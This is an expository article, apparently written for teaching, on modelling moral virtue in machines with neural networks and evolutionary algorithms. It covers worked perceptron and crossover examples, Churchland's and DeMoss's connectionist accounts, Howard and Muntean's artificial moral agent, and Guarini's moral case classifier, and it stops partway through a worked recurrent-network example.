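# Evolutionary and neural-network models of moral character in machines

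## What are virtues, neural networks and evolutionary algorithms?

Researchers in machine ethics try to build computers and robots that can take moral considerations into account when they act. The Lund philosopher Jakob Stenseke notes in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022) that the great majority of technical work in the field involves either writing moral rules into a program or having the program calculate which action has the best consequences. A smaller group of researchers starts from character, suggesting that a machine could learn something like courage or honesty as a disposition stored in an artificial neural network, and that an evolutionary algorithm could select and improve the best of many such networks. The philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean give the fullest account of this approach. In *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), they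 call such a machine an "artificial autonomous moral agent", or AAMA.

### Virtue and character

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even in a cupboard, because it would break if someone dropped it. A virtue is a much more complicated disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines it as an excellent and well-entrenched trait of character, a disposition to "notice, expect, value, feel, desire, choose, act, and react" in characteristic ways. A fragile thing shows its fragility only by breaking, but an honest person tells the truth, prefers honest friends, brings up her children to be honest and is not amused by stories of successful swindling. Philosophers call a disposition that shows itself in many ways "multi-track".

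Virtue ethics is the family of moral theories that puts such traits first. It goes back to Plato and Aristotle in the West and to Confucius and Mencius in the East. Its two main rivals, consequentialism and deontology, concentrate on acts. If somebody needs help, a consequentialist recommends helping because it will do the most good, a deontologist because a moral rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist because it would be kind. All three recommend the same act, but their disagreement matters when we ask what sort of person did the helping. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because she fears exposure is not honest, even if she has never been seen giving the wrong change. She acts for the wrong reason, and she might well act differently if nobody could catch her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue because of one action,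 or even a series of similar actions, without knowing her reasons. This warning matters for machines because a series of similar outputs is often the only evidence available.

Virtue also requires more than good intentions. A kind child may comfort a friend with a lie that harms the friend, because the child lacks practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*). This is the understanding, gained mostly from experience, of which features of a situation matter and how to bring about the good one intends. Many virtue ethicists add that the virtues are traits that contribute to *eudaimonia*, a flourishing life.

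Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people have stable traits of this kind. In *Virtues and vices*, Hurka (2020) describes "situationist" psychologists, who hold that seemingly trivial features of a situation explain more of our behaviour than we think, and that character explains less. Defenders of virtue ethics either question the psychology or reply that their philosophical claims do not depend on it. Stable traits are easier to test for in a machine, because an experimenter can present it with the same case a thousand times and change one trivial detail each time.

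### Principles and cases

If practical wisdom is a sense of what matters in a situation, could anyone write it down as rules? Moral generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and moral particularists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the particularists' most prominent argument rests on holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but can also be a reason to keep quiet. Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it allows that some features always count the same way.

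The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the most radical form of particularism as the view that there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious version grants that some may exist but holds that sound moral judgement does not depend on having them. Both sides accept that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect, which seems to guarantee that some vast function leads from complete descriptions of cases to moral verdicts. Neither side counts that function as a principle, because it would be an enormous list of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, and would explain nothing. A neural network trained on moral cases also computes a function from descriptions to verdicts without any stated principle, which is why particularism comes up so often in writing about moral machines.

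Machine ethics makes a similar contrast between "top-down" and "bottom-up" designs. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), calls a design top-down when rules, standards or theories guide how the system works, such as the Ten Commandments or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Such designs soon run into problems. A robot with a law of obedience needs another rule for when two people give it contradictory orders, and a robot that maximises the general good needs extensive knowledge of human psychology and of the effects of its actions. In a bottom-up design, the system learns by trying out courses of action and receiving rewards for praiseworthy ones, without explicitly defined rules. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, list genetic algorithms (a common type of evolutionary algorithm) and learning algorithms among the bottom-up strategies. Wallach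 thought both were far from adequate, and wrote that no learning algorithm yet matched the learning of very young children. He was judging the technology of 2009, which had far less data and computing power behind it than today's.

People still make moral choices in bottom-up design, because they pick the cases and supply the verdicts or rewards. Many designs also combine bottom-up and top-down methods. Stenseke's agents, for example, learn their dispositions from experience, but he sets in advance the goal that guides their learning. A bottom-up machine need not be particularist, even though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* also describes particularism as a bottom-up approach. A programmer could train a network on verdicts derived from a utilitarian formula.

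### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Connectionism is the view that networks like these carry out thinking, and that learning consists of changing the connection strengths. The simplest network is a single unit, the perceptron. In Stenseke's model, a virtue can be as simple as one perceptron that determines, for a given input, whether the agent acts in one way or another.

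The unit takes each feature of a case as a number, here 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the sum reaches a threshold, the output is 1, and otherwise it is 0. In this example, 1 means "permissible" and 0 means "impermissible", and only two features describe each case. The last column gives the training label, which is the verdict people have attached to the case.

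| Case | Someone dies | Lives are saved | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walk in the park | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A rescue without loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A killing that saves nobody | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diverting a runaway train from five people towards one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that the unit starts with a weight of −0.6 on "someone dies", a weight of 0.4 on "lives are saved" and a threshold of 0. For the runaway train the sum is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. This is below the threshold, so the output is 0, while the label is 1. Training by error correction changes each weight by a simple rule:

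new weight = old weight + learning rate × (label − output) × input

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Take it to be 0.2. The error, label minus output, is 1 − 0 = 1, and both inputs are 1, so both weights rise by 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. The weight on "someone dies" becomes −0.4 and the weight on "lives are saved" becomes 0.6. The sum for the train is now 0.2 and the output is 1, in agreement with the label. The other three cases still come out right: the walk gives a sum of 0, which just reaches the threshold, the rescue gives 0.6, and the killing gives −0.4. (In full training the threshold moves as well, by the same step in the opposite direction. It stays at 0 here to keep the arithmetic short.)

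The correction made a death count for less in every case, not just those involving trains. If the sum for the killing had been closer to the threshold, the same correction could have made a correct verdict wrong, so training runs through the cases many times. If some set of weights and threshold fits all the labels, the perceptron rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

Sometimes no such set exists, as the example of the funny remark shows. Let the two features be "the remark is funny" and "the occasion is a funeral". The unit should accept a joke and reject a dull remark at a dinner, but accept a sober remark and reject a joke at a funeral. The dull remark at dinner has neither feature, so its sum is 0, and the threshold must be above 0 to reject it. To accept the joke at dinner, the weight on "funny" must reach the threshold on its own. The weight on "funeral" must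 do the same for the sober remark to be accepted. But then the two weights together exceed the threshold, and the unit accepts the joke at the funeral. Because a single unit gives each feature a fixed weight, being funny cannot count for a remark at a dinner and against it at a funeral.

Adding a layer of "hidden" units between input and output solves this problem. One hidden unit can respond to jokes away from funerals and another to sober remarks at funerals, and the output unit then accepts a remark if either of them is active. So a small network can behave as holism describes if it has a hidden layer. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini describes the hidden units of a network trained on moral cases as setting up a space of similarities among the cases.

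Training a hidden layer takes a little more mathematics because the hidden units have no labels. The usual method, backpropagation, replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. It then uses calculus to work out how much a slight change in each weight would change the final error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

### How an evolutionary algorithm searches

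Error correction improves one network little by little, whereas an evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them and breeds new candidates from the best. A candidate can be anything that a string of numbers describes, such as a timetable or the shape of a wing. In this example, each candidate is a version of the single unit above, written as its two weights and its threshold. The rule that assigns the scores is called a fitness function. Here it counts how many of the four cases the unit classifies in agreement with the training label.

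| Candidate | Weight on "someone dies" | Weight on "lives are saved" | Threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 3 |
| R | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| S | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1 |

P is the unit from the last example, before it was corrected, and it fails on the runaway train. Q accepts everything, including the killing that saves nobody. Selection keeps P and Q and discards R and S.

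Crossover then makes two children by cutting both parents after the first number and swapping the rest. The first child takes its first weight from P and the rest from Q, giving −0.6, 0.9 and −0.3. The second takes its first weight from Q and the rest from P, giving 0.5, 0.4 and 0. In the first child, the killing gives a sum of −0.6, below the threshold of −0.3, and the train gives 0.3, above it. The walk and the rescue also pass, so this child scores 4, better than either parent. The second child still accepts the killing and scores 3.

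The last step is mutation, a small random change. Suppose it lowers the second child's first weight from 0.5 to 0.3, which changes none of the child's verdicts. Many mutations have no visible effect and many of the others do harm, but without them the search could only recombine numbers from the initial population. The next generation consists of P, Q and the two children, and its average score is 3.25, up from 1.75. The algorithm repeats the cycle until a candidate scores well enough or time runs out.

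All the moral knowledge in this procedure is in the score, which here comes from the labels. If the labels were reversed, the same steps would produce units that permit only the killing.

Neuroevolution is the use of an evolutionary algorithm on neural networks, and the example is a very small instance of it. Ordinary training by error correction needs the right answer for each case, but the evolutionary algorithm used only the total score. It bred from P without any record of which case P had failed. A designer can therefore score a network on how a whole simulated life turned out, even if nobody can say which single decision was the mistake. Some forms of neuroevolution, such as NEAT, a method from 2002 that Howard and Muntean take up, also change the wiring by adding units and connections during the search. Neuroevolution takes a great deal of computing because every candidate in every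 generation needs a full evaluation.

### Fitting old cases and judging new ones

A network fits its training cases when it reproduces all their labels, but it may still fail to generalise, that is, to give the right output for cases not used in training. With only four possible cases, all used in training, there was nothing left to generalise to. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are more than a million distinct cases, and no one will ever label them all.

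A network can fail on new cases because its inputs leave out a relevant feature. Wallach reports that most people would switch a runaway train to a track where it kills one person instead of five, but only a small percentage would push a large man off a bridge to stop it. These cases are identical in the example's two features, whether someone dies and whether lives are saved. No amount of training could make the network separate them until the designer added a feature that differs between them, perhaps "uses a person's body as a means".

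Overfitting is a different failure, and it is especially likely when a network has many weights and few training cases. For example, a network might be trained on fifty labelled cases with twenty features each, in which every wrong act happened to take place indoors. A large negative weight on "indoors" might reproduce all fifty labels, but the network would then return "wrong" for a nurse who brings a patient a glass of water. The weights would have captured a coincidence in the sample, and this would not show up in the training score.

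The standard check is to train the network on forty of the fifty cases and test it on the other ten. If it gets all forty right but only five of the ten, it has learned almost nothing that applies to new cases. A small test can also overstate what a network has learned, since tossing a coin gets eight or more out of ten right about once in eighteen attempts. Evolved networks need the same check, because a network can score as well on a fitness function computed from the training cases by matching a coincidence in them as by matching a real pattern. Even a large test on held-out cases measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels, so if they shared a prejudice, a network that has learned it will score higher.

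Generalisation matters to virtue because a virtue is a disposition, which concerns what would happen in circumstances that have not yet arisen. Merely memorising training cases does not give a network a disposition that extends beyond them. Good performance on new cases is therefore necessary for virtue, but it falls well short of the multi-track trait that virtue ethicists describe.

### The works in order

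The philosopher Peter Danielson published *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* in 1992, and Allen and colleagues treat his virtuous robots as an early attempt to give artificial agents ethical capacities. Paul Churchland's 1996 essay *The Neural Representation of the Social World* is part of the theoretical case for connectionism about morality. In 2006 Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, reported training neural networks to classify moral cases without giving them explicit principles.

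Howard and Muntean built on Guarini's classifiers and presented an approach based on evolutionary computation in 2014. Their 2016 paper, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, describes an agent that learns from data about typical human behaviour to label actions as right, wrong or neutral, and it proposes neuroevolution as the tool. Their 2017 paper sets the model within a theory of moral dispositions and briefly assesses an extension to NEAT. Stenseke's 2022 simulation put agents with simple network virtues into an artificial society, where they had to act and face the consequences of their actions. He has since included his work on virtue in his doctoral dissertation, *How to build nice robots* (2025), which also examines the problems of using normative ethics to design moral machines.

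## Why would anyone expect a neural network to acquire a virtue?

The idea that a neural network could acquire a virtue began with an argument about people. If a human brain is a network that learns from cases, and some people are honest or brave, then at least one kind of network can acquire honesty or courage. Most of the philosophers who developed this argument in the 1990s wanted to explain human morality, not to build anything. Howard and Muntean adopted their picture of the mind, but also needed a theory of what makes a disposition moral, because without one the argument implies nothing about networks that aren't made of neurons.

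### Moral knowledge as a map of cases

Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, worked out the best-known version of this view. His book *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) and the essay that followed it in 1996 treat moral knowledge as a trained ability to recognise things. On this account, a child learns to recognise a cruel remark or a fair share much as she learns to recognise a face, from many examples and other people's corrections, and she may never be able to say how she does it. Churchland's later essay *Rules* describes most theories of moral knowledge as attempts to find the valid rules of behaviour and the source of their validity, an approach in which he sees several problems.

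DeMoss, in *Aristotle, Connectionism, and the Morally Excellent Brain* (1998), explains the mechanism with examples from Churchland's book. Each case that enters a network produces a pattern of activity in the hidden units. Treating the activity levels as coordinates makes each case a point in a space. Training moves the points so that cases calling for the same output tend to end up close together. The average of the points for one kind of case is that kind's prototype. In a network trained to recognise faces, the points for men's and women's faces gathered around separate prototypes. In another network, trained to read printed text aloud, vowels separated from consonants as a by-product of training.

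Suppose that a network with two hidden units has learned to tell cheating from fair dealing, and that it places four of its training cases at these made-up coordinates:

| Case | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a receipt | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Selling a fake watch as genuine | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Handing back excess change | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Selling a car with its full repair history | 0.4 | 0.6 |

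The prototype of cheating is the average of the top two rows, (0.85, 0.3), and the prototype of fair dealing is the average of the bottom two, (0.3, 0.7). The network places a new case, a seller who keeps quiet about a car's worn brakes, at (0.6, 0.4). That point is √(0.25² + 0.1²), or about 0.27, from the prototype of cheating and √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, from the prototype of fair dealing. The network therefore classifies the seller's silence as cheating, although it has no rule about silence and has never been given such a case. Two people who agree about the other four cases may still disagree about this one because they place it at different points.

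Someone who believes in moral rules could reply that the network does follow a rule, which is to sort each case with the nearest prototype. But that rule is useless without the map, which contains all the moral knowledge.

In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998), Churchland then judges virtue ethics by this account, taking Aristotle as its ancient representative and Johnson, Flanagan and MacIntyre as its modern ones. The account fits virtue ethics in one respect, because the map is a theory of how a practically wise person could see what matters in a situation without consulting principles. But the evidence for the theory came from faces and printed words, and its extension to morality was a conjecture. A person can also recognise fairness without caring about it. A successful swindler, for example, needs an excellent map of honest dealing to know what his victims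 will trust.

### From recognition to character

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, had already noticed that Aristotle's ethics and connectionism suit each other. His workshop paper *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), later collected in *Android Epistemology* (1995), asks which ethical theory could guide a robot. A consequentialist robot would need to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict their results and score each result for goodness. Gips thought the scoring posed a tremendous measurement problem, because nobody knows how to add up the happiness of different people. Rules seemed more promising to him, although they conflict. Turning to virtue, he wrote that Aristotle and the connectionists both stress the immediate and the perceptual, and both rely on training more than on teaching abstract theory. He gave this idea one short paragraph and did not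 say how to build a robot that learned virtue this way.

DeMoss used the same affinity to argue that a connectionist brain can have the three capacities that, on his reading of Aristotle, make a person good. A good person knows the right ends, such as justice, which she learns by induction from particular cases. She has come to desire those ends by habit. She also sees which action would serve the end here and now, through a kind of perception that Aristotle calls *nous*.

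DeMoss's account of induction starts with the commands that adults give children, such as to give back another child's ball or let someone else have a turn. These commands are the training set. At first the child knows only that she must do these things. As cases accumulate, she notices that they all serve the same end, and so forms a concept of fairness. Deliberation then goes from the concept to the act: I should pursue fairness, sharing this cake equally is a way to be fair, so I should share it equally. DeMoss does not suppose that people recite these steps. In the network, the cases set the weights, and a new situation that resembles the old ones activates the pattern for fairness.

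The commands are equally consistent with other goals. A child who returns the ball and waits for her turn might have learned to be fair, to obey adults or to avoid punishment, and no example in the training set distinguishes these motives while the adults are in the room. This is the previous section's problem of coincidences in the sample, except that here a good motive coincides with a bad one.

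DeMoss has more difficulty accounting for desire than for induction. He holds that activating the learned pattern for an end both recognises the end and disposes the network to pursue it. His best example is a crab that detects food to its right. The crab's network connects perception to the muscles of its arms and pincers, so when it classifies something as food it is already beginning to reach for it. A face-recognition network has no such connection, and DeMoss grants that its end is only to identify faces and that the form of its output is arbitrary. Most moral classifiers are closer to the face recogniser in this respect. Even human beings can recognise an end without pursuing it, as when someone clearly sees that she should apologise but doesn't. Aristotle devoted much of a book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to such weakness of will.

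DeMoss argues that networks have ends of their own, borrowing from *Connectionism and the Mind* (1991) by William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen. They suggest that training gives a network the goal of fitting its states to its environment, because it reduces the network's errors. But it is the training procedure that reduces error, by a measure the designer chose. The single unit that learned to permit diverting the train had no goal of matching its labels, and it did nothing more to match them once training ended.

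The argument also needs a standard for judging the training set, because a child who grows up among thieves could acquire firm loyalty to the gang and skill at burglary by the same mechanism. William Casebeer looked for this standard in biology. His dissertation (Casebeer 2001), which preceded his book *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003), treats morality as a matter of proper biological function, partly fixed by our evolutionary history, and emphasises skilful action, or "know how". The proper function of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts helped our ancestors survive by pumping it, so a heart that fails to pump is defective. If moral dispositions also have functions, some of them can be defective in a similar sense, whatever a particular family or gang teaches.

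Casebeer must first answer G. E. Moore's "open question" argument. Someone who knows that an act serves a biological function can still sensibly ask whether the act is good, so "good" does not seem to mean "serves a biological function". Casebeer replies by drawing on W. V. Quine, who denied a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. A more practical worry remains, because natural selection may also have favoured hostility to outsiders, and a function of that kind would be a poor guide to virtue. Howard and Muntean do not appeal to biological function. Their agent inherits whatever is good or bad in the behaviour it learns from.

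### Does moral thinking also need language?

Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, shared the connectionist view of the brain but thought that Churchland had left out a large part of moral thinking. Clark's *Word and Action* (2000) criticizes accounts of moral knowledge that stress know-how learned from examples at the expense of rules and principles. He argues that moral thought depends on the interplay between the two, and especially on how people use language.

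Language can change how a person classifies a case, even when she has met no new cases and nobody has corrected her earlier verdicts. For example, someone who laughs at a cruel joke may stop when a friend says "imagine he were your brother". Language also lets people with different upbringings compare their verdicts. Members of a hospital ethics committee can ask one another which feature of a case made the difference, and a member who cannot name one may start to doubt her own verdict. Principles are useful here even if they have exceptions, because they draw attention to a feature that somebody overlooked.

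DeMoss's own best example supports Clark. An undergraduate in a lunch queue reaches for a ham sandwich and hesitates, because "suffering pigs" has moved close to "suffering persons" in her space of cases. DeMoss treats this shift as the insight of practical wisdom, but it presumably came from what she had been reading about animal rights for an ethics course.

Churchland accepted most of this. In his reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), he agreed that human moral thinking involves both the wordless mechanisms of the brain and the largely verbal "scaffolding" of the social world around it. Clark responded in *Making Moral Space* (2000), where he listed their points of agreement and said they still disagreed about the role of moral talk, the nature of morality and the idea of moral progress. Churchland had a similar disagreement with Daniel Dennett. According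 to DeMoss, Dennett thought that language lets people retain, review and rearrange their own concepts, while Churchland thought that networks with feedback connections could explain conscious thought without this extra layer.

Clark accepts that a network can learn moral distinctions from cases, but his argument defeats the stronger claim that such learning is all there is to moral competence. This matters more for a machine than for a brain. Churchland could take language for granted because every human brain he was describing belonged to someone who talks. A network whose inputs are coded cases and whose outputs are labels has no language. If it fails to account for a patient's consent to an operation, nobody can point this out to it, so its trainers have to add cases in which consent makes a difference and train it again.

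### Howard and Muntean's argument

The philosophers so far were explaining brains that already belong to moral agents. Howard and Muntean want to show that an artificial network could acquire moral dispositions too. Their argument, in outline, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. What makes a disposition moral is the role it plays between situations, the agent's other states and the agent's behaviour. This is moral functionalism.
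2. Things that consist of quite different materials can play the same role. Philosophers call this multiple realisability.
3. People acquire virtues much as they acquire practical skills, by practice on particular cases.
4. Neural networks, with an evolutionary algorithm to select among them, can acquire skills of this kind from data about cases.
5. Therefore, an artificial network could acquire dispositions that play the role of virtues.

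Clocks illustrate the first two premises. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch share almost no parts, but both are clocks because both keep time. If honesty is also defined by what it does, an honest agent does not need neurons. These premises establish only that artificial virtue is possible, and they would equally support a machine with a different sort of morality. Howard and Muntean acknowledge that moral functionalism is compatible with the main approaches to ethics, and that there can be a functionalism of rules, utility or rights. The case for a machine that learns virtues therefore depends heavily on the comparison with skill.

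They take this comparison from the philosopher Julia Annas, who argues in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) that we can usefully compare the reasoning of someone exercising a virtue with that of someone exercising a practical skill. Nobody becomes a pianist by memorising a theory of piano playing, and a good pianist can play pieces she never practised with her teacher. Both features suit neural networks well, and philosophers still find the comparison attractive. *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, points out that AI models generalise from examples as people do, and concludes that teaching an AI to act well is a lot like cultivating virtue in a human being.

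But people also learn to recognise edible mushrooms from examples, so learning this way does not by itself make the result a virtue. Annas's comparison is about reasoning. She distinguishes skill from mere routine, and her skilled learner tries to understand why her teacher does things a certain way so that she can go beyond what she was shown. A network that reproduces labels may be closer to the routine. Aristotle noted another difference between skill and virtue. A spelling teacher who misspells a word on purpose is still a good speller, but someone who treats others unjustly on purpose is worse than someone who does so by mistake. It seems that a person can have a skill without being committed to using it well, but cannot have a virtue without that commitment. Howard and Muntean call the analogy between moral development and learning a skill "a convoluted topic" and leave a deeper analysis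 for later.

Four working hypotheses connect the argument to the design of a machine. The computational hypothesis is that computing techniques can simulate or implement how humans make moral decisions. The agent-centred hypothesis is that a model should start from the agent's lasting traits rather than from evaluating single actions. The case-based hypothesis is that a model should learn from particular cases rather than apply principles, in line with moral particularism. The soft-computing hypothesis is that neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and fuzzy logic (in which statements can be true to a degree) suit this work better than conventional programs with exact instructions.

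A model can satisfy some of these hypotheses without satisfying the others. A robot that calculates the greatest happiness satisfies only the computational hypothesis. Howard and Muntean describe Guarini's 2006 work as explicitly case-based but only partly agent-centred, and they credit Gips and Danielson, among others, with adopting some of the hypotheses. A model that prefers cases can still use rules. In Muntean and Howard's *Artificial moral agents* (2014), rules may supply the starting population for the evolutionary algorithm or correct its results, as long as they are not the main structure of the program.

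Even if we grant all four premises, the argument is missing a step. The fourth premise is about a skill that a network can learn from data, here classifying actions, while the conclusion is about virtues. To connect them, we must assume that the role of a virtue consists in how the agent sorts and responds to cases, or at least that this is close enough for a first model. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the kind of functionalism behind it.

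### Three kinds of moral functionalism

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed analytical moral functionalism as a theory of what moral words mean. They start from folk morality, the network of moral opinions that ordinary speakers share. Some of these opinions connect descriptions to moral words (causing pain is usually wrong), some connect moral words to each other (if someone has a right to a thing, it is wrong to take it), and others connect moral words to motivation (people who judge an act wrong tend to avoid it). Written out in full, folk morality would be one very long sentence:

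T(right, wrong, fair, …)

Replacing each moral word with a variable gives the sentence T(x, y, z, …). Wrongness is then whatever property must replace y for the sentence to be true. David Lewis had used this method for theoretical terms in science, where "gene" means roughly whatever does what the theory of heredity attributes to genes. Ordinary opinions contain contradictions, so Jackson uses a "mature" folk morality, the version that would remain after people removed them.

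Danielson's version, which Howard and Muntean call "rational moral functionalism", makes rationality central. He builds on David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation, in which a rational agent keeps to moral constraints as long as others cooperate too. If two farmers each gain more from helping one another with the harvest than from working alone, each has a reason to become the sort of person who keeps her promises to people who keep theirs. In Danielson's theory, anything that interacts rationally in this way can be a moral agent, including a corporation or a computer program. He tested such agents in simulated games. Howard and Muntean object that egoism and utilitarianism are both rational, so rationality alone cannot be a complete guide to morality.

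In their own "moral dispositional functionalism", a trait is moral because of its role in the agent, which is to shape how the agent responds to situations. The agent acquires the trait by learning from data about human behaviour. The theory does not require a definition of "wrong" or a proof that being moral benefits the agent. In this sense, their claim is weaker than both Jackson and Pettit's and Danielson's. Stenseke (2021) draws on the theory in *Artificial virtuous agents*, which combines moral functionalism with connectionist learning in his own version of artificial virtue.

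The best-known objections to moral functionalism concern the analytical version. Nick Zangwill's *Against Analytic Moral Functionalism* (2000) argues that the opinions linking descriptions to moral words are substantive moral claims, not truths by definition. Someone who thinks that the pain of foreigners does not matter has made a terrible moral mistake, but he still understands the word "wrong". This objection does not affect Howard and Muntean, who can agree that every training label is a substantive moral claim.

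In *Analytical Moral Functionalism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (2009), Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine a distant planet where people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise, blame and decide what to do, but have a different mature folk morality. To simplify, suppose maximising welfare plays the role of rightness here and respecting certain duties plays it there. If that role fixes the meaning of "right", then a visitor who says "that act is right" does not contradict an Earthling who says it is wrong. They would be using one word for different things, as when one person uses "bank" for a riverbank and another for a place that lends money. But they surely do disagree, since each thinks the other is making a moral mistake.

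Howard and Muntean offer no theory of the meaning of "right", so this argument does not refute them either, but a related problem affects them. Two networks could each learn from the typical behaviour of a different society, one of which keeps slaves. Both could reproduce the patterns in their data equally well, and each could acquire dispositions that play the role of moral traits in its society. We want to say that one network has learned something false about slavery, but neither the learning procedure nor the mere idea of a functional role lets us say so. Jackson could appeal to what folk morality would become after people had removed its inconsistencies, and Casebeer could appeal to proper functions. Howard and Muntean would have to add such a standard from outside the data.

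### Reading behaviour without reading minds

Howard and Muntean model moral behaviour and largely leave out moral reasoning, judgement and justification, which they consider harder for any artificial agent to capture. They want the agent to be able to justify its actions by reconstructing its decisions, but they allow that a justification can be a rationalisation after the fact. They defend this approach by pointing out that scientific models often work at a single level and treat everything below it as a "black box", described only by what it does. For example, an economist can predict how a rise in the price of bread will affect sales without knowing the chemistry of hunger.

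The artificial agent likewise responds to visible patterns in what other people do, which makes it a "behaviour reader". It does not need what psychologists call "mind-reading", the everyday ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. A dog that moves away when a man raises his stick may have no idea what the man intends, and need only have learned what usually follows a raised stick. Howard and Muntean count animals among the behaviour readers, along with some artificial moral agents and agents that are not individuals, such as companies. This keeps their demands on the machine low, because it can learn to classify what people do without first having a theory of other minds.

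Howard and Muntean's agent does receive some information about minds, however. In their lifeboat example, the description of a case includes the human actor's intentions. They explain that these intentions are "just data, with no special status", and that no internal function of the agent corresponds to them. A number stands for an intention just as another number might stand for how many people are in the boat. Somebody therefore has to judge what the actor intends before the case reaches the network. A network given only the actor's behaviour could not distinguish a passenger who gives up her seat out of kindness from one who has taken a bribe to do it.

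Leaving out the agent's own motives is a more serious omission. The first premise defines the role of a moral disposition by situations, behaviour and the agent's other states, which surely include her motives and reasons. A model that represents only the situation and the verdict leaves these out. A person's reasons help define her honesty, so a model of honesty cannot ignore them the way an economist ignores chemistry, which has no part in defining a sale. A functionalist can make this objection without appealing to souls or consciousness.

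Howard and Muntean could answer that motives show up in behaviour if we look at enough situations. The fearful shopkeeper from the previous section might cheat once she felt safe, and if the data contain such situations, a network has to learn the honest response to them as well. This answer works for her, but not for every dishonest motive. A shopkeeper who is convinced that God sees and punishes every theft never believes that she can escape detection, so she gives correct change in every situation that an honest shopkeeper would. The two differ only in why they do it.

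Howard and Muntean mention that a more developed model could encode the agent's own mental states. That would be a start, but those states would also have to help determine what the agent does. If someone adds an input labeled "motive" to a network and sets it to "kindness" by hand, the network has a description of a motive but is not moved by it. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent must have intentions, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, though it need not be conscious. A functionalist could accept all three requirements as parts of the role, and meeting them takes far more than sorting cases correctly.

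Groff and Symons (2023) reject the whole approach. They hold that practical wisdom, as Aristotle describes it, depends on neither rules nor generalisation, and that no program could contain it. If they are right, DeMoss, who makes induction from cases the source of our knowledge of ends, has misread Aristotle. His defenders can reply that something in people's brains must change when experience makes them wiser. But that reply works only if the change consists in learning to generalise from cases, which Groff and Symons deny. Their argument is about full Aristotelian virtue, so even if it succeeds, a network could still learn to classify cases as a wise person would.

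## What did the first neural networks trained on moral cases learn?

Marcello Guarini's experiments began as a test of moral particularism. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, one of its best-known defenders, rejects moral principles of every kind, and critics had asked him how anyone could then learn right from wrong. He suggested that neural networks might show how, since they learn from examples without stated moral rules. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), Guarini explored this suggestion by training networks on short cases about killing and letting die. He concluded that the networks might manage nontrivial classification, but that "reclassification", or revising an earlier verdict, was more problematic.

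Guarini wanted to understand human moral reasoning. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), his chapter in the collection *Machine Ethics*, he distinguishes this purpose from the practical one of building robots that can deal sensitively with people. Howard and Muntean based their artificial agent on networks that Guarini had designed for a different purpose from theirs.

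### The cases and the network

Guarini describes a later version of the network, the Moral Case Classifier, in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013). Its cases involve two people, Jack and Jill, and two actions, killing and allowing to die, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The label is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one.

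| Case | Label |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence, to defend the innocent; the lives of many innocents are saved | 1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die; freedom from an imposed burden results | 1 |
| Jack kills Jill; freedom from an imposed burden results | −1 |

The last two rows come from an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, music lovers kidnap you and connect you to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought that you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Some people agree with her about the violinist but not about abortion, because they think that disconnecting him only allows him to die while abortion kills. Guarini chose the labels to match these people's judgments, without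 taking a position on whether they are right.

The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. It receives a case one phrase at a time, with each phrase encoded as a pattern of numbers across the input units, so it needs a memory of earlier phrases. After each phrase, it copies the values of the hidden units to 24 "context" units, which feed them back to the hidden units along with the next phrase. A network with this kind of loop is called recurrent.

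### One case, phrase by phrase

A miniature version with one hidden unit and one context unit is enough to show how this works. Its weights are made up, and it follows one rule:

new hidden value = tanh(input from the phrase + stored value)

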